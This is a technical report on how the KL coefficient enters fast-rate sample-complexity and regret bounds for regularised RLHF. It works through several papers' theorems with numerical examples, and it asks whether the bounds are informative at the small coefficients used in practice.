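# How the KL coefficient enters fast-rate bounds for RLHF, and whether the bounds say anything at the coefficients used in practice

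## The KL coefficient, the regularised objective and fast learning rates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, usually in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. They then collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, subtracting a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and its weight is the KL coefficient, β.

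Since 2023 theorists have proved that the KL penalty can reduce the number of samples a learner needs. Without it, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best achievable result. With it, about 1/ε can be enough. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000. But these bounds also contain 1/β, which is large at the small KL coefficients β that people tend to choose when training language models. Are the 1/ε guarantees still informative at those coefficients?

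### The objective and its optimum

The theory treats a language model as a policy, a rule π that assigns to each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. A prompt arrives from some fixed distribution, the model answers once, and the answer earns a reward r(x, y). Theorists call a problem of this shape a contextual bandit: the prompt is the context and the whole response is a single action. The regularised objective is

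$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and the KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree. A larger β keeps the model near its starting point and a smaller one gives the optimiser more freedom to chase reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it.

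This objective has an exact maximiser, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to train models without a separate reinforcement learning stage:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one.

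Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective shows why this is the maximiser. For each prompt, J(π) becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals $\pi^*$. The suboptimality ε of a policy, which is the gap between its objective value and the best one, is therefore β times its KL divergence from the optimum. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise equates learning to accuracy ε in the objective with learning the optimal policy to KL accuracy ε/β. The same ε is thus a looser requirement on the policy when β is small. For example, ε = 0.01 requires a divergence of at most 0.01 at β = 1, but at most 0.1 at β = 0.1.

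A prompt with three possible responses shows how strongly β shapes the optimum. Suppose the reference policy mostly gives the worst one.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.60 | 0.439 | 0.0003 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.362 | 0.020 |
| Good | 1 | 0.10 | 0.199 | 0.980 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, so the optimal policy reweights the reference policy only mildly. Expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.38, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.07. At β = 0.1 the multipliers are 1, 148 and 22,026, so the good response gets nearly all the probability. Expected reward is then 0.99 and the KL divergence is 2.18.

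### Why β means nothing without the reward scale

The optimum depends on the reward and the coefficient only through the ratio r/β, so a coefficient can't be interpreted without the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward and β by 10 leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. The objective and ε both grow tenfold, but the ranking of policies stays the same. In the example above, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 at β = 0.1 give the same optimum as rewards of 0, 5 and 10 at β = 1.

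*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) trained language models with KL coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, which look very large next to the usual RLHF settings. The paper attributes this to the large magnitude of its reward, a negative mean squared error.

Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because Z(x) absorbs the constant. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma. The optimal policy therefore depends only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt, relative to β. If B is the reward range, the difference between the largest and smallest possible reward, then the scaled reward range B/β is the number to compare across papers and training runs, because it stays the same when the rewards and β are multiplied by the same factor. It is 1 for the first optimum in the table and 10 for the second.

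The odds of the best response against the worst are $e^{B/\beta}$ times higher under the optimum than under the reference policy. If B/β = 10, a best response that is one-sixth as likely as the worst under the reference policy becomes about 3,700 times as likely under the optimum. The same exponential affects how many draws it takes to sample from $\pi^*$ by rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a reward gap of 1 between the average and the best response and a coefficient of 0.1, where the acceptance rate is roughly 0.00004, or one draw in about 22,000.

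### Rates, regret and the assumptions behind them

The sample complexity of a learning method is the number of samples it needs to return, with high probability, a policy whose suboptimality is at most ε. Depending on the setting, a sample is a numerical rating of one response or a comparison of two. Sample complexity grows as 1/ε² under the slow rate and 1/ε under the fast rate, so halving ε requires four times as much data under the slow rate and twice as much under the fast rate.

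When the learner has to answer prompts while it learns, theorists measure regret instead: the sum, over T rounds, of the suboptimality of the policy used in each round. Slow-rate regret grows as √T and fast-rate regret as a power of log T. After a million rounds √T is 1,000, log T is about 14 and its square about 190. The Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analysis finds both kinds of growth in one algorithm, with the strength of regularisation deciding which applies. (A multi-armed bandit is the simplest case, with a fixed list of actions and no prompts.)

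Both rates include a factor for how rich the set of candidate reward functions is, usually measured by its covering number. This is the smallest number of functions such that every candidate lies within a chosen distance of one of them on every prompt and response. For example, if each reward is a known feature of size at most 1 multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, 50 functions cover the set at a distance of 0.01. If each reward is instead a sum of ten features, each with its own weight between 0 and 1, and the features' sizes add up to at most 1, a grid of 50¹⁰ functions is enough. The bounds use the logarithm of the covering number, which is at most about 39 in this case.

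The standard fast-rate theorems assume realisability, meaning that the true reward function belongs to the candidate set. This is a strong assumption for a reward model fitted to human preferences. If it fails, some error remains however much data the learner collects, and a small β magnifies that error. At β = 0.1, overestimating one response's reward by 0.1 multiplies its odds against every other response by e, or about 2.7.

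Comparisons need one more ingredient, a link from rewards to picks. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller prefers one response to another with probability 50% if their rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 99.3% if it is higher by 5. Unlike the optimisation step, this model depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every true reward would raise the 73% to 88%, and the difference would show in the labeller's choices. So if the reward stays in Bradley–Terry units, β can be interpreted on its own. At β = 0.1, one unit of KL divergence cancels a reward gain of 0.1, which would move a labeller from 50% to 52.5%. If a developer rescales the reward model before the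 last stage of training, this interpretation no longer holds unless they rescale β by the same factor.

### Where the fast rates came from

For a long time, nobody had shown that regularisation reduces the amount of data needed. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) recounts that a 2017 paper by Neu and colleagues unified many regularised algorithms but left open whether regularising has a statistical benefit. Xiong and colleagues then set up RLHF as the KL-regularised contextual bandit described above. For rewards linear in d features, their online algorithm needs about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, where γ measures how informative a comparison is in the worst case. This is the slow rate, and β does not appear in it. Their analysis covered the regularised objective but did not use the penalty's effect on learning.

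*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) gave the first 1/ε rate obtained through regularisation. It studies a related problem, in which agents explore an unknown environment by making their paths as unpredictable as possible, and shows that a number of trajectories proportional to 1/ε is enough. It then applies the method to ordinary rewards with an entropy bonus of weight λ, where the number becomes proportional to 1/(ελ). An entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses uniformly at random, so λ corresponds to β, and the bound already contains the inverse coefficient. The bound also grows with the eighth power of the number of steps and the fourth power of the number of states.

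Zhao and colleagues brought the fast rate to contextual bandits and RLHF, by an argument in which the loss depends on the square of the error in the reward estimate. With the reward range held constant, their two-stage algorithm needs on the order of

$$\max\!\Big(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\ \frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon}\Big)\cdot\log N$$

samples, where N is the covering number and D² measures how well data from the reference policy pins down the reward of every response. They claim the 1/ε rate only when ε is sufficiently small, a condition that short summaries of the result tend to lose. They also proved a lower bound, meaning a number of samples that no algorithm can beat on every problem: the smaller of log N/(βε) and log N/ε², for coefficients below 1/4. The factor 1/β is thus a real cost of the problem. Later papers extended fast rates to regret, to purely offline data and to games between several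 learners, and *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) surveys that growth while adding a version for the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction.

These papers use different notation for the KL coefficient. Rafailov and colleagues call it β, as this report does, and Xiong and colleagues call it η. Zhao and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues, use η for 1/β, so a large η means weak regularisation in their papers but strong regularisation in Xiong and colleagues' paper.

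### Four tests for a vacuous bound

A correct bound can still give the user no information at the settings that matter. To be informative there, it has to pass four separate checks.

The reference policy requires no preference data. Its KL penalty is zero, so its objective value is its average reward, while the optimum's value is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, limits the gap between the two to B²/(8β), and the gap can never exceed B. With B = 1 and β = 1, the reference policy is within 0.125 of optimal (the true gap in the three-response example is 0.062). A theorem that guarantees ε = 0.2 after a million comparisons is therefore weaker than the guarantee a developer already has after supervised fine-tuning. At β = 0.1, the lemma gives 1.25, which is worse than the trivial limit of 1, and the example's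 true gap is 0.52. The reference policy can be further from optimal when the coefficient is small, so a bound can more easily improve on it.

According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta used about 1.5 million existing comparisons and 1.4 million new ones for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. A few million is therefore a reasonable benchmark for a large project, though well-funded developers could collect more. With ε = 0.1 and γ of about 0.2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Xiong and colleagues' slow-rate bound requires about 260,000 comparisons for 10 features, which is feasible, but 2.6 billion for 1,000 features, some 900 times the Llama 2 total. Such a bound may still explain which quantities make learning hard, but nobody can use it to decide how much data to buy.

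A fast-rate bound must also beat the slow rate at the accuracy the user wants. At β = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, 1/(βε) is 1,000 and 1/ε² is 100, so the fast-rate bound is ten times worse than the bound available without regularisation. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* combines both rates in one expression that grows as 1/(ε·max{ε, β}), so β has no effect once it is smaller than ε. Better proofs will not remove this limit in general. For offline bandits with a finite list of actions, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds, both where regularisation is strong enough for the fast rate and where it is too weak.

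Finally, the bound has to concern something the user cares about. All of these theorems bound suboptimality in the regularised objective, and a policy can be optimal by that measure but still have a mediocre reward. In the example at β = 1, the optimum has zero suboptimality but an expected reward of only 0.38, while always giving the good response would yield 1. At β = 0.1 the shortfall is only 0.01. Some users want the penalty for its own sake, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate and keeping the policy's answers varied. For them the regularised objective may be close to the right target. For users who want reward, Tiapkin and colleagues calculate how small the regularisation must be. Their entropy bonus shifts the value of a policy by up to about λ times the number of steps, so λ has to shrink in proportion to ε to keep the shift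 below ε. Substituting that into 1/(ελ) gives 1/ε² again.

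## Reading a fast-rate bound: where the coefficient enters

The inverse coefficient 1/β can appear in several places in a fast-rate bound, raised to different powers. For example, Zhao and colleagues' two-stage bound has 1/β in one term and 1/β² in the other. The 1/β comes from converting errors in the estimated reward into losses in the regularised objective, and the 1/β² comes from how accurate the estimate must be before that conversion is useful.

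### From reward error to suboptimality

Suppose a learner fits an estimated reward $\hat r$ and computes the policy $\hat\pi$ that would be optimal if the estimate were right, so $\hat\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. Let $\Delta=\hat r-r$ be the error on each response. The suboptimality of $\hat\pi$ is β·KL($\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*$). Both policies reweight the same reference policy, so their ratio depends only on Δ, and for a single prompt

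$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

When Δ is small compared with β, the two terms are approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\Delta)}{\beta},\qquad \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\Delta)}{2\beta}.$$

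The average error appears in both and cancels. What remains is Var(Δ)/(2β), which is quadratic in the error.

The cancellation happens because the objective is flat at its maximum, so a small step away from $\pi^*$ lowers it only in proportion to the square of the step. A reward error of Δ shifts log-probabilities by Δ/β, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that shift, Δ²/β². The objective multiplies the divergence by β, which cancels one factor of 1/β and leaves a loss proportional to Δ²/β.

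Zhao and colleagues turn the approximation into an inequality that holds for errors of any size. They move in a straight line from the true reward to the estimate and apply the mean value theorem, which gives some reward function f on that line for which

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_f}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big],$$

where $\pi_f$ is the optimal policy for f. (Their lemma also states an exact equality, which as printed lacks a factor between 0 and 1 that the appendix proof carries. The inequality is unaffected.)

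The rate now follows from ordinary regression. If the learner fits the reward by least squares to n ratings, then with probability at least 1 − p the squared errors summed over those ratings stay below roughly 16B² log(2N/p), however large n is, where N is the covering number. The mean squared error therefore falls as 1/n, and the suboptimality as B² log(N/p)/(βn). Reaching suboptimality ε takes on the order of B² log(N/p)/(βε) ratings.

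Earlier analyses of the same objective got 1/ε² because they bounded the loss by the average absolute error, which falls only as 1/√n. They split the loss into two averages of the reward error, one under $\pi^*$ and one under $\hat\pi$, plus the difference between the two policies on the estimated objective. They dropped that difference, which can't be positive because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the estimated reward, and then bounded the two averages separately. Most of the looseness comes from the separate bounds, which ignore that the averages nearly cancel because the policies are nearly identical. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the looseness to dropping the difference. But the difference equals −β·KL($\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi$), which is itself quadratic in the error, so dropping it only about doubles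 the bound when errors are small.

### An example with two responses

Take one prompt, two responses and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one half. The first response is truly worse by δ/2, but the learner estimates that it is better by δ/2, so the estimated gap is wrong by δ. Under $\pi^*$ the odds of the first response are $e^{-\delta/(2\beta)}$, and under $\hat\pi$ they are $e^{\delta/(2\beta)}$. Putting these into the formula for the KL divergence gives a loss of

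$$\frac{\delta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\delta}{4\beta}\Big).$$

The hyperbolic tangent of a small number is about the number itself, and for large numbers it levels off at 1. The loss is therefore about δ²/(8β) when δ is small compared with β, and about δ/2 when δ is large compared with β. With δ = 0.01:

| β | Probability of the worse response under the learned policy | Loss | δ²/(8β) |
|---|---|---|---|
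| 1 | 0.501 | 0.0000125 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 |
| 0.01 | 0.622 | 0.00122 | 0.00125 |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.0049 | 0.0125 |
| 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.0050 | 0.125 |

The same mistake causes about a fortieth as much loss at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.001. With the stronger regularisation, the learner still gives the better response nearly half the time, which is close to the optimal rate. At β = 0.001, it gives the wrong response almost every time and loses the full reward difference of δ/2, as it would without any penalty. The quadratic formula is still a valid upper bound in the last row, but it is 25 times too large.

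The older analysis, which bounds the two averages separately, is instead loose when β is large. At β = 0.1, it bounds the loss by 0.01, which is 80 times the true loss. At β = 0.001, its bound is only twice the true loss, so a sharper proof could improve it by at most a factor of two.

The two regimes meet at a reward error of about 4β. If the error after n ratings is about 1/√n, the learner needs around 1/(16β²) ratings to reach that error, which is about 6 ratings at β = 0.1 and 62,500 at β = 0.001. These counts are for a problem with only two responses. The general theorem has the same 1/β², multiplied by factors for coverage and for the size of the reward class.

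The factor 1/β is also a worst case over problems. In the first section's three-response example, suppose the learner overrates the fair response by 0.1. The loss is 0.0012 at β = 1 and 0.0019 at β = 0.1, so dividing the coefficient by ten multiplies the loss by only 1.6. The increase is small because the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the fair response just 2% of the probability, so the error has little variance under that policy. The full factor of ten appears when the true rewards of competing responses are close together relative to β, as in the two-response problem, and a bound that holds for every reward function has to cover that case.

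### Two-stage sampling and its burn-in

The inequality above is hard to use in practice because it involves the squared error under $\pi_f$, a policy the learner can't sample from because it depends on the unknown true reward. Rating responses from the reference policy makes the estimate accurate on responses that policy gives often, but $\pi_f$ may favor different ones. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives 98% of its probability to a response that makes up only 10% of the reference data.

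Zhao and colleagues solve this by sampling twice. In the first stage, the learner collects m ratings of responses from the reference policy, fits a preliminary reward, and computes the optimal policy for that reward. In the second stage, it collects n ratings of responses from this intermediate policy, refits the reward on all m + n ratings, and returns the optimal policy for the refitted reward.

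This works only if the intermediate policy resembles $\pi_f$, and this requirement is where β enters for the second time. Suppose both reward estimates are within β of the truth on every response. The preliminary reward then differs from f by at most 2β, so the two policies' exponential weights differ by a factor of at most e², as do their normalising constants. The probability ratio between the policies is therefore at most e⁴, or about 55, which is large but depends on neither β nor the number of responses. Second-stage data therefore controls the error under $\pi_f$ up to this constant factor.

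An accuracy of β on every response is demanding. The first stage only controls the average squared error under the reference policy, and the data coverage D² is the conversion factor: the squared error on any one response is at most D² times that average. To bring the result below β², the average has to fall below β²/D². It falls as B² log(N/p)/m, which gives the burn-in. The theorem's two sample sizes are

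$$m\sim\frac{D^2B^2}{\beta^2}\log\frac{N}{p},\qquad n\sim\frac{B^2}{\beta\,\epsilon}\log\frac{N}{p}.$$

The burn-in m does not depend on ε, so even a user who accepts a rough answer needs the full burn-in. The main term n exceeds m only if ε < β/D², and only then does the total grow as 1/ε. The reward range cancels from this comparison, except that it sets the units of ε and β.

In the three-response example, if the candidate rewards can vary freely from response to response, D² is 10, the inverse of the smallest reference probability. At β = 0.1, the threshold is ε = 0.01. For a reward that is linear in d features, Zhao and colleagues point out that a well-chosen reference policy achieves D² of order d, and no policy can bring D² below d. The next table uses D² = 100, the best case for 100 features, with B = 1 and ε = 0.01, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

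| β | Burn-in, D²/β² | Main term, 1/(βε) | Main term dominates when ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.00001 |

Reducing β tenfold raises the burn-in a hundredfold and the main term tenfold, so when β is small, the burn-in accounts for most of the samples.

The constants hidden in the theorem raise the data requirement further. The proof takes m to be at least 128 times the expression above. For the first section's ten-feature reward class, with β = 0.1, B = 1, the ideal D² of 10, stages of equal size and a 5% chance of failure, the burn-in comes to about 12 million ratings, about four times the number of comparisons behind Llama 2. This figure also reflects a finer cover of the reward class, which the proof needs because the permitted distance shrinks with β²/D².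 The distance falls from the 0.01 used in the first section to 1/16,000, and the logarithm of the covering number rises from 39 to about 90. In the main term, the e⁴ from the probability ratio and a factor of 43 from the regression step multiply to about 2,300. Theorists don't usually tune such constants, so the true requirement is probably much smaller, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

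Zhao and colleagues also prove a version without D². It uses density-ratio coverage C, restricted to policies within a KL divergence of 2B/β from the reference policy, and needs on the order of C/(βε) samples when the reward range is constant. This version has no separate burn-in, but coverage multiplies the main term. A smaller β can also raise the bound indirectly, because it permits policies further from the reference and so can increase C.

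The paper's experiments are small and use synthetic data, with five possible actions, ten-dimensional contexts, and a reference policy that chooses uniformly at random. Over ten repetitions, splitting the samples equally between the two stages left a much smaller suboptimality than drawing all of them from the reference policy, and the coefficient markedly affected how many samples learning took. These results support the mechanism, but the uniform policy gives each action a fifth of the data, which is close to ideal coverage. A language model choosing among whole responses provides far worse coverage.

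### Logarithmic regret without a coverage assumption

A learner that can keep collecting data doesn't have to rely on the reference policy's coverage. Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyse one such algorithm, KL-UCB (UCB stands for upper confidence bound), which by design overestimates the reward of responses it has little data on.

The algorithm needs a measure of how little it knows. It looks for two candidate reward functions that agree closely on everything rated so far but disagree about the response in question. Formally, the uncertainty of response y to prompt x is

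$$U(x,y)=\sup_{R_1,R_2}\frac{|R_1(x,y)-R_2(x,y)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_i\big(R_1(x_i,y_i)-R_2(x_i,y_i)\big)^2}},$$

where the sum runs over past data and λ is a positive constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. In each round the learner fits a reward to all its ratings by least squares and adds a bonus of w·U(x, y), capped at 1, where w is a width parameter. It then answers from the optimal policy for the inflated reward. With a suitable width, the inflated reward is at least as high as the true reward on every response, with high probability.

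Without the bonus, a learner can keep underrating a good response. If it underrates the response by 0.5 at β = 0.1, it divides the response's odds relative to correctly rated alternatives by e⁵, or about 148, so it rarely collects the ratings that would correct the mistake. With a smaller β, the same error reduces the odds even more.

The bonus also solves the problem of the unknown policy $\pi_f$. When every error in the inflated reward is an overestimate, the relevant squared error can only increase along the line from the true reward to the inflated one. It is therefore largest at the inflated reward, whose policy is the one the learner uses. The data then comes from the right distribution, so the bound needs no D² factor. Since the inflated reward exceeds the true reward by at most twice the bonus, the loss in each round is at most 4/β times the expected squared bonus.

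Summing over the rounds gives a total of the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1. The largest value this total can take over any sequence of T prompts and responses is the eluder dimension, d(T). It measures how often the learner can encounter responses whose rewards it is still uncertain about, with greater uncertainty counting for more. Suppose there is one prompt and K = 10 responses with unrelated rewards. With λ = 1, a response's squared uncertainty is 1 before its first rating, then 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the total over a million rounds is at most about 121. For rewards linear in d features, the eluder dimension is of order d·log T.

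The resulting bound, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\;d(T)\,\log\frac{NT}{p}\Big).$$

In both examples d(T) already contains a logarithm of T, so the regret bound grows as log² T. The proof sets w² = 16 log(NT/p). The theorem in the main text sets w itself to this value, but the stated bound requires the proof's version. For a plain list of K responses, both d(T) and log N grow with K, so the regret bound grows as K². Ji and colleagues reduce this to K. The next section covers their result, the lower bounds and the extension to multi-step problems.

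The online bound has no burn-in, but its main term includes the eluder dimension. Converted to sample complexity, the bound is about d(T)·log N/(βε). With d linear features, this is of order d²/(βε), while two-stage sampling with ideal coverage needs the larger of d²/β² and d/(βε). Two-stage sampling is therefore better for ε below β. For ε above β, the online bound is smaller than the two-stage bound, but the slow rate of d²/ε² is smaller than both. The online algorithm has an advantage when the reference policy covers the features badly, because its bound is then smaller than the two-stage burn-in for any ε above βd/D².

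Combining the constants in the proof gives a regret bound of 64/β times d(T)·log(NT/p). With ten responses, 50 possible reward values for each, β = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 4.3 million after a million rounds, or 1.9 million with the most favourable λ that the proof allows. A learner that ignored all feedback and always answered from the reference policy would have a regret of at most a million over the same period. The bound falls below that learner's maximum regret only after about 2.3 million rounds. The problem is small enough that a developer could instead rate each response a few thousand times.

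Neural reward models raise a separate problem that doesn't depend on β. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) considers functions built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks. With d input variables, their eluder dimension is at least $(R/4\alpha)^{d/2}$, where R sets the scale of the functions and α is the smallest disagreement that counts as a surprise. If R/4α is 10, 40 input variables allow at least 10²⁰ surprises. This definition counts all surprises equally, whereas KL-UCB's weights each by its squared size. The weighting divides the number by a factor of order 1/α², which leaves it exponential in d. Because each round contributes at most 1, the eluder dimension can't exceed T, but a value near T is enough to make the regret bound useless. The lower bound comes from a worst-case sequence of inputs. Real prompts may produce far fewer surprises,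 but a developer can't use the theorem to check whether they do.

### What the theorems assume

Both theorems require realisability, and both ignore limits on computation. They assume the learner finds the exact least-squares fit in the reward class and the exact optimal policy for it. Zhao and colleagues call the second operation a planning oracle and suggest approximating it with rejection sampling, among other methods. Rejection sampling takes a lot of computation at small β, where the first section gave a figure of one accepted draw in 22,000. KL-UCB also has to compute the uncertainty of every response by searching over all pairs of candidate reward functions, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network.

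Reinforcement learning runs stop short of the optimal policy. If a run stops 0.05 below the best achievable value of its own objective, the policy is 0.05 short of optimal even with a perfect reward model. More preference data will not close that gap, and neither sample size accounts for it. A developer who wants to apply a guarantee of ε = 0.01 needs reason to think the optimisation error is well below 0.01.

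The theorems discussed so far also assume numerical ratings. The 2025 paper omits comparisons on the grounds that newer applications, such as training on mathematics problems, have an absolute reward. It states that its results extend readily to comparisons. The 2024 paper covers comparisons, where a factor of $e^B$ replaces $B^2$ in both the burn-in and the main term. A later section explains where that factor comes from.

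### When the reward class is wrong

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop the assumption of realisability. Misspecification, their name for its failure, arises for example when a learner fits a linear function to a reward that depends on interactions between features. They measure the misfit by ζ, the largest error that the best function in the class makes on any prompt and response. Their algorithm is KL-UCB with ζ added to the bonus, so that the inflated reward stays above the true one. For contextual bandits they state a regret bound of order

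$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[d(T)\,\log\frac{NT}{p}+T\zeta^2\Big].$$

With ζ = 0 this is the 2025 bound. Otherwise the second term grows in proportion to T, so misspecification adds about ζ²/β to the bound in every round. We would expect this form from the derivation above if the reward error were permanent instead of shrinking. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ζ = 0.05, the addition per round is 0.0025 at β = 1, 0.025 at β = 0.1 and 0.25 at β = 0.01. This addition stays below ε only if ζ is below √(βε). For ε = 0.01, ζ can be at most about 0.032 at β = 0.1 and 0.0032 at β = 0.001.

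When the KL coefficient β is very small, ζ²/β overstates the unavoidable loss. A policy that is optimal for a reward within ζ of the truth everywhere can lose at most 2ζ, by the same first-order argument that gave the older analyses their slow rate, and 2ζ is smaller than ζ²/β once β falls below ζ/2. But a learner may not find the best function in its class, because least squares can choose one that fits the collected data well and is much further off elsewhere.

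The theorem's Tζ² term may need a larger coefficient, perhaps one that depends on the complexity of the class. The 2025 proof required λ to be at most half of w², but Hong and colleagues keep w² logarithmic while requiring λ to exceed a quantity that grows with Tζ². If the earlier argument carries over unchanged, the bonus may then be too small to cover the error in the fitted reward. The dependence on β is more certain because it comes from the shape of the objective.

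The larger difficulty in applying the result to a language model is that ζ is defined as the worst error over all possible responses, including strings of repeated tokens and other text that no labeller has ever seen. If the best reward model in the class gives a single such string a score of 0.9 when it deserves 0, then ζ is at least 0.9, and the bound allows a loss per round larger than the whole reward range for any β below 0.8. Hong and colleagues leave error measures tied to the policy's own responses to future work, along with preference feedback and heavy-tailed reward errors. They note that a KL penalty alone can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Their algorithm also takes ζ as an input. If ζ is unknown, they suggest running several copies with different guesses and selecting among them, which adds a loss that the stated bound doesn't include.

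## Finding the accuracy at which the fast rate takes over

We need a matching lower bound to establish where the fast rate begins, because a better proof could move the starting point given by an upper bound alone. Theorists have proved lower bounds for four versions of the problem, and in all four the slow and fast rates meet at ε = β, up to constants and logarithms. The required number of samples grows as 1/(βε) when ε is below β, and as 1/ε², the rate without a KL penalty, when ε is above β.

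Suboptimality is β times the KL divergence from the optimal policy, so ε = β corresponds to a divergence of 1. The fast rate therefore begins once the learned policy is fairly close to the optimum. For a 200-token answer, a divergence of 1 averages 0.005 per token.

### Why the two rates meet at ε = β

Return to the previous section's problem with two responses that the reference policy gives equally often. One response is better by g, but instead of a wrong estimate the learner now has no evidence about which it is. Its safest choice is to leave the probabilities equal, which costs

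$$\beta\log\cosh\!\Big(\frac{g}{2\beta}\Big).$$

A lemma in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* shows that no other choice has a smaller average loss over the two possibilities. As with the wrong estimate, the loss is about g²/(8β) when the gap is well below β and approaches g/2 when the gap is well above β.

With n ratings, a learner can't reliably detect a gap smaller than roughly 1/√n. Setting g = 1/√n gives the loss that may remain after n ratings. At β = 0.01:

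| Ratings n | Remaining loss | Slow-rate formula, 1/(2√n) | Fast-rate formula, 1/(8βn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 625 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000125 | 0.0005 | 0.0000125 |

The two formulas cross at the 1/(16β²) ratings found earlier, which is 625 here, and the loss at that point is 1.3β. The change to the fast rate is gradual, so ε = β marks only roughly where it happens.

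### The lower bound for general reward classes

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a theorem by repeating the two-response problem over M equally likely prompts. For each prompt, one response has an expected rating of 1/2 and the other 1/2 + c. Ratings for one prompt carry no information about the others, so the learner faces M separate problems, each with 1/M of the data. There are 2^M possible reward functions, which makes log N about 0.69M. (The last line of the proof sets N itself equal to M, but the theorem's log N requires the count of 2^M.)

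For ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, they prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\log N}{\beta\,\epsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\epsilon^2}\Big)$$

ratings on some problem of this kind. The proof chooses c just large enough that failing to learn the better responses costs more than ε. When ε is below β/64, the loss is quadratic in the gap and the proof uses c = 8√(βε). Otherwise it uses c = 64ε. Finding the better responses takes on the order of M/c² ratings, which gives the two terms. The theorem's conditions keep c below 1/4, as the construction requires.

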